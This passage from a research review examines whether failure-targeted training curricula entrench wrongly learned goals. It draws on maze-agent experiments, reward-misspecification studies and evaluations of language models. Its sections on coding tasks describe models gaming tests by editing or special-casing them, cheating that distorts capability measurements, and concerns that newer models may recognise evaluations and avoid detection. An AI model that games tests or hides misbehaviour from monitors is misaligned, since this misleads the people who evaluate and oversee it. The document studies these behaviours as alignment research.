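The argument that failure-targeted curricula strengthen wrong goals assumes that training does not correct the goal as the agent becomes more skilled. A curriculum changes its levels over time, so an agent may learn its goal mostly from early levels and its skill mostly from later ones. The assumption then depends on whether later training can still change that early goal.

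### Agents trained on one object and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether a goal learned early survives later training, using agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Each maze contained one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point and ended the episode, and every other step subtracted 0.1. They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on one of eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 including the original 12. Each stage lasted 3 million training steps.

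To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never seen.

Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two objects, so the choices could have been inconsistent. To check, Brown and Young scored every object for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

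Agents trained in two stages kept their early preferences. For example, an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already reach the new goal by heading for red things, so it had less need to learn about the shape. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

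### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also developed latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of goals it trained on. The method replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten hidden variables, which determine a value for each colour and shape. An object's value $v$ is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the object is the only one in the maze, the method predicts that the agent will reach it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

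The method simulates training by repeatedly adjusting the hidden variables to increase the chance of reaching the current goal. It adds a small bonus for randomness, weighted by $\tau$, because real agents pursue their goals imperfectly. At the fitted value $\tau = 0.698$, the goal's value settles at $1/\tau\approx1.43$, where the agent reaches the goal about 81% of the time.

Let $u$ be the list of feature values, and let $\phi$ be a list with a 1 for each of the goal's two features and a 0 for the others. If only the goal is in the maze and a stage runs until the values settle, it changes them by

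$$u\;\leftarrow\;u+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot u}{\phi^{\top}K\phi}\,K\phi.$$

The table $K$ describes how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another, and its diagonal shows how readily the agents learn each feature. Brown and Young estimated $K$, $\tau$ and a starting value by adjusting them until the simulated agents made choices like those of the real ones. The diagonal entry was largest for crosses, at 8.88, compared with 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamonds.

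Suppose all values start at zero and the agent trains on a red diamond. Red rises to 0.80 and diamonds to 0.63, which add up to the value of 1.43. Crosses fall to −0.20 because their table entries for red and diamonds are negative. When training switches to a red cross, that object already has a value of $0.80-0.20=0.60$. The agent therefore has only 0.83 left to gain instead of 1.43, and part of that gain goes to red. Crosses end at 0.36, compared with 0.97 for an agent trained only on the red cross.

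The first three rows of the table follow from this formula. The last row uses Brown and Young's version of the formula for mazes with a second object. The percentages are predictions for mazes with a cross and a diamond of the same colour, counting only episodes in which the agent reaches one of them.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Chooses the cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 | 30% |
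| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 | 73% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 44% |
| Red diamond, then red cross with a worthless red diamond also in the maze | 0.89 | −0.06 | 1.74 | 86% |

The third agent should still choose the diamond slightly more often, even after a whole stage of reward for reaching a red cross. Its second stage never contained a diamond, so it lost nothing by preferring diamonds. In the terms used for the cheese mazes, those levels were non-distinguishing. When the old target is present but worthless, as in the last row, heading for it wastes time, and the calculated preference reverses. This is a prediction of the model, and Brown and Young report the persistence results only for agents trained without a second object.

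The model predicted the agents' preferred object in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 77.28% of cases, so earlier training mattered. A version that used both goals but not their order was right in 87.10%, so order explained little of the overall variation.

The model scored 0.151 on the measure Brown and Young used to fit it, where lower is better, and random guessing scored 0.368. When they fitted the model only to one-stage agents, it still predicted two-stage agents with a score of 0.185. They used one kind of network, one training run per agent, and at most two stages per pipeline, whereas a curriculum may change its levels thousands of times.

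### Agents that outgrew a wrong goal

Agents sometimes abandon a proxy goal during a single training run. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a grid with cheese. They placed the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent first drifted up and left, then headed reliably for the top-left region, taking a route over the cheese when it could. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese.

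Elliott and colleagues explain such stages with a theory of an idealized learner, in which simple policies come first and more complex ones replace them as evidence accumulates. Roughly, after $n$ episodes the learner favours the policy with the smallest value of

$$nG+\lambda\log n,$$

where $G$ is average regret and $\lambda$ measures the policy's complexity. Suppose that going to the cheese has a $\lambda$ that is 10 higher than going to the corner, and that the corner policy loses 0.9 whenever the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in two thirds of episodes, the learner switches after about 70 episodes. If it is elsewhere once in a thousand, the switch takes about 131,000. Real training follows this theory only loosely, but the example shows how rare distinguishing levels could let a proxy goal last a long time without making it permanent.

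The tree-chopping agent that Shah and colleagues trained also changed its behaviour late, after it had become so skilled at chopping that it destroyed most of its forests. Each forest had room for ten trees. The probability of a new tree appearing was about 0.29 per step when nine were standing, but one in a million when the forest was empty. The agent worked in 256 forests at once, so even if all of them had been bare, a tree would have appeared in one of them about every 3,900 steps. The agent therefore still got occasional evidence of the consequences of chopping. It first learned to spare the last three trees, and eventually chopped freely only when at least seven were standing.

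In this case, the agent's skill led it into situations that exposed its wrong goal. But in the version where empty forests never regrew, the same skill removed any chance to learn more. A maze curriculum can always supply another level, so running to the wrong place does not use up a mouse's chances to learn.

In the game with monsters and shields, more training alone did not stop agents from collecting too many shields once the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on 25-step episodes for at least 3 billion steps, by which time performance had stopped improving, and the agents still collected too many. Agents trained on 100-step episodes collected shields at only about the rate of an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

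Even the short episodes contained evidence about the right goal, but an agent that always preferred shields lost little in them. Shah and colleagues trained separate agents for each episode length. Their results show that agents learn the right goal from the longer episodes, but not whether an agent that had already learned to prefer shields would change that preference if its episodes became longer.

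### Agents that stop learning

A curriculum might present the right levels only after the agent has lost some of its ability to learn from them. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. The paper mainly studied prioritized level replay, but also tested ACCEL and a curriculum based on learnability.

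The agent's return declined when replay training on the simplest tasks was extended from 2 billion to 5 billion steps. Its network parameters kept growing, and its reward predictions remained a poor guide to which attempts would go well. On the most complex tasks, the curriculum kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability scores. A curriculum could likewise keep selecting mazes with displaced cheese after the mouse had lost the ability to learn from them.

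Obando-Ceron and colleagues improved the results by limiting the size of the parameters and changing how the network learned to predict reward. With both changes, the agent's return kept rising through 5 billion steps. The changes also helped under domain randomization. The researchers do not claim that curricula cause the decline, and their experiments measured only skill. An agent that has stopped learning also stops gaining skill, so loss of plasticity could limit how well it pursues a wrong goal as well as how well later training corrects that goal.

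Obando-Ceron and colleagues also trained agents on small tasks, then medium ones, then small ones again. The agents with the two changes kept more of what they had learned on the medium tasks. The same stability might help an agent keep a wrong goal, unless the later levels give it a reason to change.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity? (2025)* links loss of plasticity partly to parameter growth, which makes each training update smaller relative to the network's parameters. It proposes raising the effective learning rate again, which can restore some of the conditions under which networks learn new features early in training. This might make it easier to correct a goal late in training, but the proposal is about learning in general and provides no direct evidence about goals.

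### Early and late training in language models

Research on language models suggests that late training can leave values unchanged because its data do not distinguish between them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions models took on topics such as immigration. Developers usually train a model first on example answers and then on pairs in which one answer is preferred. The example answers largely set the models' positions, and two standard sets of preference pairs changed them little. In most of those pairs, the two answers differed more in style than in position.

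Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs of answers that took opposite positions. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization moved the models partway towards positions they had rarely taken before. Proximal policy optimization hardly moved them, probably because it penalizes departures from the earlier model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. Late correction may therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the data.

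In an informal comparison, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that two Gemini models trained only on example answers scored much like the finished versions on safety tests. The team warned against assuming the same of other model families. Later training may have put little pressure on the models to change, so the similar scores don't show that they would resist change. Answering questions is also only loosely comparable to an agent choosing a destination.

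### When a curriculum introduces distinguishing levels

Any conclusion about curricula from these results is an inference, because none of the experiments that measured goals or values used a failure-targeted curriculum. Obando-Ceron and colleagues used such curricula but measured only skill.

The premise that the goal stays wrong is well supported if training never includes levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Brown and Young's agents kept old preferences that did not reduce their reward, and the agents in the monster game still collected too many shields after billions of training steps on short episodes.

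If goals learned early persist, introducing distinguishing levels early could help the agent keep the intended goal. A mouse that first learns to value cheese in many places would already expect reward from cheese in the corner, so it would have less reason to start valuing the corner itself. This extends Brown and Young's result from colours and shapes to positions, which they did not test. The mouse would also need enough skill to sometimes reach cheese outside the corner, or the early levels would teach it little.

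If the new levels were introduced late, the mouse would first have time to become good at reaching the corner. Its proxy return would probably rise and then fall as the new levels corrected the goal, so the result would depend on when training stopped. The tree-chopping agent shows that such a correction is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw something similar when they extended domain randomization and their agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. For the correction to work, pursuing the old goal in the late levels would have to lower the mouse's true return, as pursuing the worthless diamond does in the worked example, and the mouse would still have to be able to learn from those levels.

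## Whether more capable models pursue proxies more effectively

A failure-targeted curriculum is one of many ways to make an agent more capable. Others are a larger network, longer training and better sensors, and researchers have compared weaker and stronger systems that differ in each of these ways. If the stronger systems usually pursued wrong targets more effectively, the worry about curricula would be more plausible, even though the comparisons did not test a curriculum.

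### A faulty reward and a wrongly learned goal

Most of this evidence concerns faulty rewards, which reinforce something the designer didn't want. The worry about curricula is about agents that learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a designer wants a mouse to find cheese in a maze but mistakenly rewards it for reaching the top-left corner. This mouse may behave just like one that came to prefer the corner under a correct reward, but further training affects the two differently. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse with the correct reward gets nothing for reaching the corner, so training pushes it towards the cheese, whereas the mouse with the faulty reward still gets the full reward at the corner, so training strengthens its habit of going there.

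A regret-based curriculum would keep selecting that maze under the correct reward but drop it under the faulty one, because a mouse that runs to the corner has almost no regret under the faulty reward.

Experiments with faulty rewards can therefore show whether agents use greater skill to reach a wrong target and how much harm results, but they are poor evidence about whether a wrong goal survives training with a correct reward.

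### Larger networks with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic comparison in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated environments with nine deliberately faulty rewards, then scored the agents by the true reward. They call the faulty reward the "proxy reward", but unlike the proxy goals described so far, it was the reward the agents trained on.

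The researchers varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

| Environment | Fault in the reward | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
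| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| COVID policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari flying game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
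| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp and was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped them on the ramp, which can keep the average speed higher. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 20 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 18, the average is 18. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 19, but the waiting car never reaches its destination.

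The larger networks in this example found a different behaviour that the faulty reward favoured, rather than pursuing the same target more skilfully. In terms of the earlier model, the proxy share rose. A correct reward would have discouraged the new behaviour. A wrongly learned goal can still lead to an abrupt switch, as when better predictions sent the planning mouse from the cheese to the corner, but these experiments did not test that case.

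Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways, with less uniform results. When they let the traffic agent control its cars more precisely, its faulty reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. Giving the COVID agent better information through more infection testing had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, with a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

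A more capable agent may exploit a faulty reward that looked reasonable early in training. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated across an agent's episodes, but stronger agents still exploited the difference. The correlation was measured only in situations the agent visited, and a stronger agent can reach others where it may not hold.

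Some of the harm depends on whose interests define the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward was the expected cost, for a patient who needed the cheapest treatment. At the paper's prices of \$0.32 per unit of insulin and \$1,350 per emergency visit, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, though a richer patient might well prefer it for the lower risk.

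Greater skill sometimes increased both the proxy and the true reward. Riverraid agents rewarded for surviving with little shooting lived longer when they had larger networks, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. The theorem on incomplete objectives guarantees eventual harm under its assumptions, but larger networks caused no harm with four of these nine rewards. They did cause harm with the other five, but that proportion doesn't indicate how often harm occurs elsewhere, because the researchers chose the faults in the rewards.

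### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

By 2025, researchers were asking similar questions about language models trained to write software with reinforcement learning. This training can reward a model when its code passes a set of automatic tests. If the model can also pass by editing the tests or writing code that detects them, the reward is faulty. Exploiting such a fault is called reward hacking.

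A model could also learn to aim at passing tests even if training never rewarded cheating. If only correct programs pass in training, "pass the tests" and "do what the instructions ask" lead to the same behaviour, so the training tasks are non-distinguishing levels. If a model later cheats, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it learned to do so this way or by being rewarded for cheating.

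In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks that separate the two goals. They took coding problems from two established collections and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the instructions. In one version, a single test required a wrong answer, and in the other, two tests required incompatible answers. The main prompt told models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. No honest solution could pass, so the pass rate measured how often models cheated.

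Stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, was tested on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. It cheated on 76% of the tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with incompatible tests. On self-contained programming problems with one wrong test, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

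The cheating rate combines inclination with skill, much as proxy return combines $g$ and $k$. A model that tries to cheat on 80% of tasks and succeeds in half of its attempts has a rate of 40%. Another that tries on 60% and succeeds in 90% of its attempts has a rate of 54%, though it is less inclined to cheat. The higher rates among stronger models could therefore be partly due to greater skill at cheating. Consistent with this, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating on a hard task requires time to understand the software.

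The same model cheated at different rates under different instructions. On the programming problems with incompatible tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. The prompts did not significantly change the models' scores on ordinary tasks. On SWE-bench, letting models end the task by asking for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. We would expect a sentence in the prompt to matter less if a model had a fixed goal of passing tests by any means.

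### When cheating affects the measure of capability

Comparing capability with cheating requires a measure of capability that cheating does not distort. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had trouble getting one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs or used forbidden methods so often that the estimate depended mostly on how the evaluators counted those attempts.

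| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it cautions that prompts and task wording also affect such rates. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

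The 11.3-hour figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. By that measure, the model that cheated most was not the most capable. But the standard method counts every cheating attempt as a failure, so it lowers the score of a model that takes a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Sol looked stronger on a benchmark of command-line tasks, where *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a score of 88.8, just ahead of the 88.0 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

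### Newer models that cheat less

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards include tests on impossible tasks, both in coding and in operating a computer through its screen. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The technology site All Things How reports the coding figures for Claude Opus 4.7.

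| Model | Coding | Coding, with a prompt against cheating | Computer use | Computer use, with a prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | – | – |

Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and cheated less in every condition. Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default but much less when the prompt forbade it, which may reflect better attention to instructions more than a changed goal. The differences may also be less reliable than they look. All the coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 trials for each model. With only 40, the gap between 45% and 37.5% would be three trials.

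Later cards also describe changes in both directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model outperforms its predecessor, Mythos 5, on most tests of ability. In an automated audit, it misbehaved less than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught it getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic judged that it did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. Even so, this behavior resembles passing tests by violating the instructions.

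OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger improvement. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in simulation. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

A lower rate of detected misbehaviour doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a better goal. OpenAI warns that models may recognize when they are being evaluated, and it found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Before Astra's release, METR cautioned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to avoid detection. These concerns make the results less reassuring, but they don't show that newer models pursue wrong goals more effectively.

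### Whether failures look goal-directed

If greater capability makes models pursue wrong goals more effectively, their failures should become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving a model the same question at least 30 times. They split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is zero for a model that always picks the same wrong option, and one for a model whose errors follow no consistent direction.

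The mouse example shows what to expect from this measure if the worry is right. Suppose the mouse's proxy share is 0.9 and, when it gets lost, it is equally likely to end up in any of ten dead ends. In a maze with the cheese away from the corner, a mouse with a skill of 0.5 reaches the corner in 45% of attempts, the cheese in 5% and each dead end in 5%. Variance makes up about 41% of its error under a squared-error version of the measure. If skill rises to 0.9 and the goal stays the same, variance's share of the error falls to about 18%, because the mouse now fails mostly by going to the corner.

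Hägele and colleagues found a different pattern in language models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions. Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions, partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But it also rose across attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but much less consistent with each other.

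Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on all groups of questions. The remaining errors became more consistent with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed as inconsistent or became more so, although that trend was noisy.

A further experiment bears more directly on whether models become skilled at pursuing a goal before they learn the right one. The researchers trained networks of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. This is the reverse of the order that would cause concern. But the training data showed moves towards the correct target at every step, so the networks had no proxy to learn.

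The main results have the same limitation, since Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful fault in the reward. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. When the objective is poorly specified, they expect the second to dominate as models become more capable, because the other sources of error shrink. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Pan and colleagues.

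Their measure can also classify purposeful behaviour as incoherent. If a model cheats in half of its attempts at the same impossible task and honestly stops in the other half, its outcomes vary widely, even though each act of cheating may be skilful and aimed at passing the tests. Conversely, a model that repeats the same factual mistake has a large bias without pursuing any goal. The finding is good evidence that many failures on long, hard tasks are erratic, but it does not show how models behave when they can reach a wrong target, as in *ImpossibleBench*. The commercial models in the study were also several generations old by late 2026.

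### What else changes between generations

Two generations of a commercial model may differ simultaneously in size, training data, rewards, safety training and the selection of training tasks. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from the mix of its initial training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. If Astra's developers also changed which tasks it trained on, comparing it with Sol could not separate the effect of that change from the others. Likewise, when a newer model cheats more, comparing it with its predecessor cannot show whether task selection was the cause.

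To isolate the effect of a curriculum, researchers would have to train copies of one model with the same reward and amount of experience, varying only the rule for selecting tasks. None of the comparisons above does this.

The selection rules suggest that a curriculum's effect depends on whether the reward is correct. Suppose 1% of a model's coding tasks have tests that contradict the instructions. An honest model fails these tasks every time, so a curriculum that selects for failure keeps selecting them, just as it would keep selecting mazes with unreachable cheese. The mouse can't earn the reward in such a maze, but the coding model can earn it by cheating. A curriculum based on learnability would not select these tasks until an attempt at cheating succeeded, and would then select them more often until cheating worked most of the time. With domain randomization, they would remain 1% of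 the training.

This is only a prediction from the selection rules. It implies that the same curriculum could correct a wrong goal when the reward is right and teach one when the reward is faulty. Repairing the tests would remove the incentive to cheat in training, but the model would still have to work out what unclear instructions mean.

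## Whether broader competence improves the reading of intent

Working out what someone wants is partly a skill, though the argument that curricula strengthen wrong goals treats an agent's skill and its goal as separate. An agent may have to notice which actions earn reward, watch what a partner does or interpret an unclear instruction. If training levels hide the goal but leave evidence about it, an agent that uses the evidence earns more reward than one that always pursues the same target. A curriculum that targets failure would then keep selecting levels where the agent misread the goal, and broader training would make the agent better at identifying the goal as well as at navigating.

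### A mouse that has to find out which target pays

In the cheese mazes, the goal never changed, so the mouse didn't have to work out what it was during an episode. Suppose instead that every maze contains a piece of cheese and a dish, and the mouse makes ten trips per episode, choosing one of the two each time. The goal is the cheese in 90% of mazes and the dish in the other 10%, and the two kinds of maze look alike. A trip to the right target earns a point 90% of the time, and a trip to the wrong one 5% of the time.

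At the start of an episode, the odds are 9 to 1 that the goal is the cheese. If the mouse tries the dish and gets a point, that result is 18 times as likely when the dish is the goal as when the cheese is. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{dish}\mid\text{point})}{P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{point})}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.05}=2.$$

The probability that the dish is the goal rises from 10% to 67%, so the mouse should now prefer the dish. Its network only has to store the rewards received and adjust the mouse's behaviour accordingly, without calculating the probability.

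The table compares the average points per episode for two simple policies, first with the original mixture of mazes and then with a mixture in which half the mazes reward the dish.

| Policy | 10% dish mazes | 50% dish mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the cheese | 8.15 | 4.75 |
| Try the cheese once, then switch to the dish if there was no point | 8.19 | 8.00 |

With the original mixture, a mouse gains only 0.04 points by using the evidence, so domain randomization gives it little reason to learn to do so. But a mouse that always goes to the cheese has a regret of 8.5 in dish mazes and none in cheese mazes, so a curriculum with accurate scores would select dish mazes. If dish mazes made up half of training, using the evidence would gain the mouse 3.25 points.

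The curriculum would also distort the mouse's expectations. A mouse that learned to expect both goals equally often would be 95% sure that the dish was the goal after one point at it, when it should be only 67% sure in the original mixture. It would use evidence better but be too easily misled by stray points.

### An agent that worked out hidden rules

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned to make inferences during an episode in a simulated 3D world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Each task had a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules for how objects turned into other objects. The agent often couldn't see some or all of these rules. One test task started without a black cube. The agent could make one by bringing the right pair of objects together, but combining the wrong pair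 destroyed objects it needed.

During training, the agent had one to six attempts at each task. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory. It earned reward for as long as the goal was satisfied, so it earned more if it discovered the rules early and acted on them.

The trained agent improved with repeated attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, without further changes to its network. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as a group of 100 people who had practised in the same world.

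Bauer and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training tasks. One drew them uniformly from the pool. Another tried each task ten times and kept it only if the agent's scores varied, were not already too high, and differed enough from those of a policy that did nothing. The third was a version of robust prioritized level replay, which favours tasks with high estimated regret. Both selective methods did much better than uniform sampling, on the first attempt and on later ones. Replay outperformed the other selective method, especially when the agent had many attempts, which suggests that choosing tasks by estimated regret particularly helped the agent learn from its own experience. The comparison used one training run per method, although the researchers had seen little variation between runs.

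The replay score counted only the agent's last attempt at a task. Early errors could come from sensible exploration, but errors in the last attempt suggested that the agent had failed to use what it had found. Counting only the last attempt would also help with the mazes that look identical but have cheese behind different doors. A mouse with one attempt can't avoid failing in half of them, but with several it can find the right door and return to it.

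This is the best experimental support for the idea that failure-targeted curricula teach inference. But the agent always received a description of the goal, so it had to infer how the world worked, not what its designers wanted. It learned to follow the descriptions in training, where the goal changed from task to task and an agent that always pursued the same target would have failed most of the time. Bauer and colleagues did not test what the agent would do if a description fitted two different goals.

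The agent could also learn from a demonstration, though it had never trained with one. When a more specialized agent controlled its body during the first attempt, it did better afterwards than without this help. The agent with the misleading partner kept copying that partner, but the main test used only competent demonstrators, so it does not show whether this agent would have stopped copying a bad one.

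### Cooperating with new partners

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to reading a person's intentions. It used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare and deliver food together, to test whether practising in many kitchens would help an agent cooperate with partners it had never met.

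An agent that practises with a copy of itself in one kitchen often learns habits that other partners don't share. The researchers illustrated this with a simpler game in which two players, red and blue, earn points for standing on different green squares. In one pair, red might learn to go up and blue to go down, while another pair learns the reverse. If red from the first pair then plays with blue from the second, both go up and fail.

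Researchers usually address this by varying the agent's training partners. Jha and colleagues instead varied the kitchens, using a generator that could produce about $10^{17}$ solvable layouts, and kept a copy of the agent as its only partner. They compared the resulting agents with two kinds trained in a single kitchen. FCP agents had practised with many partners. E3T agents had practised with a partner that sometimes acted randomly, and had also learned to predict their partner's actions. All the methods used 3 billion training steps.

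In 100 new kitchens, the FCP and E3T agents earned nothing with new partners. The agents trained across many kitchens did much better there, and also did better with new partners in five standard kitchens they had not trained in. More practice in one of those five improved their cooperation in it but made them worse in the 100 new kitchens.

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained across kitchens scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in the kitchens used for the test. Still, people found them the most adaptable and least frustrating of the agents, and they collided with their human partners least often. They may have scored lower than E3T partly because they went along with the plans of people who were playing badly.

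The two players shared every reward, so training rewarded the agent for fitting in with its partner. But it may have learned general habits, such as keeping out of the way, that work with many partners without requiring it to infer what they intend. The generator also chose kitchens at random, so the result supports varied training, not targeting failure. Jha and colleagues point out that Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried unsupervised environment design in Overcooked in 2024, and that the resulting agents cooperated poorly with new partners in new kitchens. However, the generator in that 2024 study could produce impossible kitchens, which may have made training less useful.

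The ability to anticipate other people could also serve a harmful goal. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether similar training could produce a machine that can harm unfamiliar people in many different situations.

### Language models and ambiguous tasks

Language models have to infer goals whenever a request has more than one reasonable meaning. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking people and models to label sentences X or Y without telling them what the labels meant. Each sentence had two relevant features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" could be labeled X because it mentions an animal or because it mentions an outdoor location.

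More labelled examples gradually reveal which feature matters. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has a one-in-two chance of ruling out one of the explanations, so both still fit after five examples in only about 6% of cases.

The researchers compared language models of the time with human participants and an ideal Bayesian learner. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did better than the participants but worse than the ideal learner. It was a large model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Davinci, a similarly large model without this training, did much worse, as did smaller models that had it.

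Tamkin and colleagues then trained davinci on 272 prompts, each containing several sentences whose labels had two possible explanations. Afterwards it did as well as text-davinci-002, even with features absent from this training. A second copy of davinci, trained on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, did not improve.

The models are out of date, but the comparison between the two kinds of training is still informative. When only one feature varied, a model could give the right labels without comparing explanations. Training improved inference only when the correct answer depended on choosing between explanations. A curriculum would similarly need levels where several goals are plausible and the evidence favours one, because many new mazes with the same unambiguous goal would not teach an agent to choose between goals.

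The small amount of training also suggests that davinci already had much of the necessary ability but didn't use it, so it would count as capable of the task by Shah and colleagues' definition.

### Supplying the goal through language

A language model that already predicts well what people want could help train an agent that doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tested this with a mouse in a maze game where the cheese was usually or always near the upper right corner.

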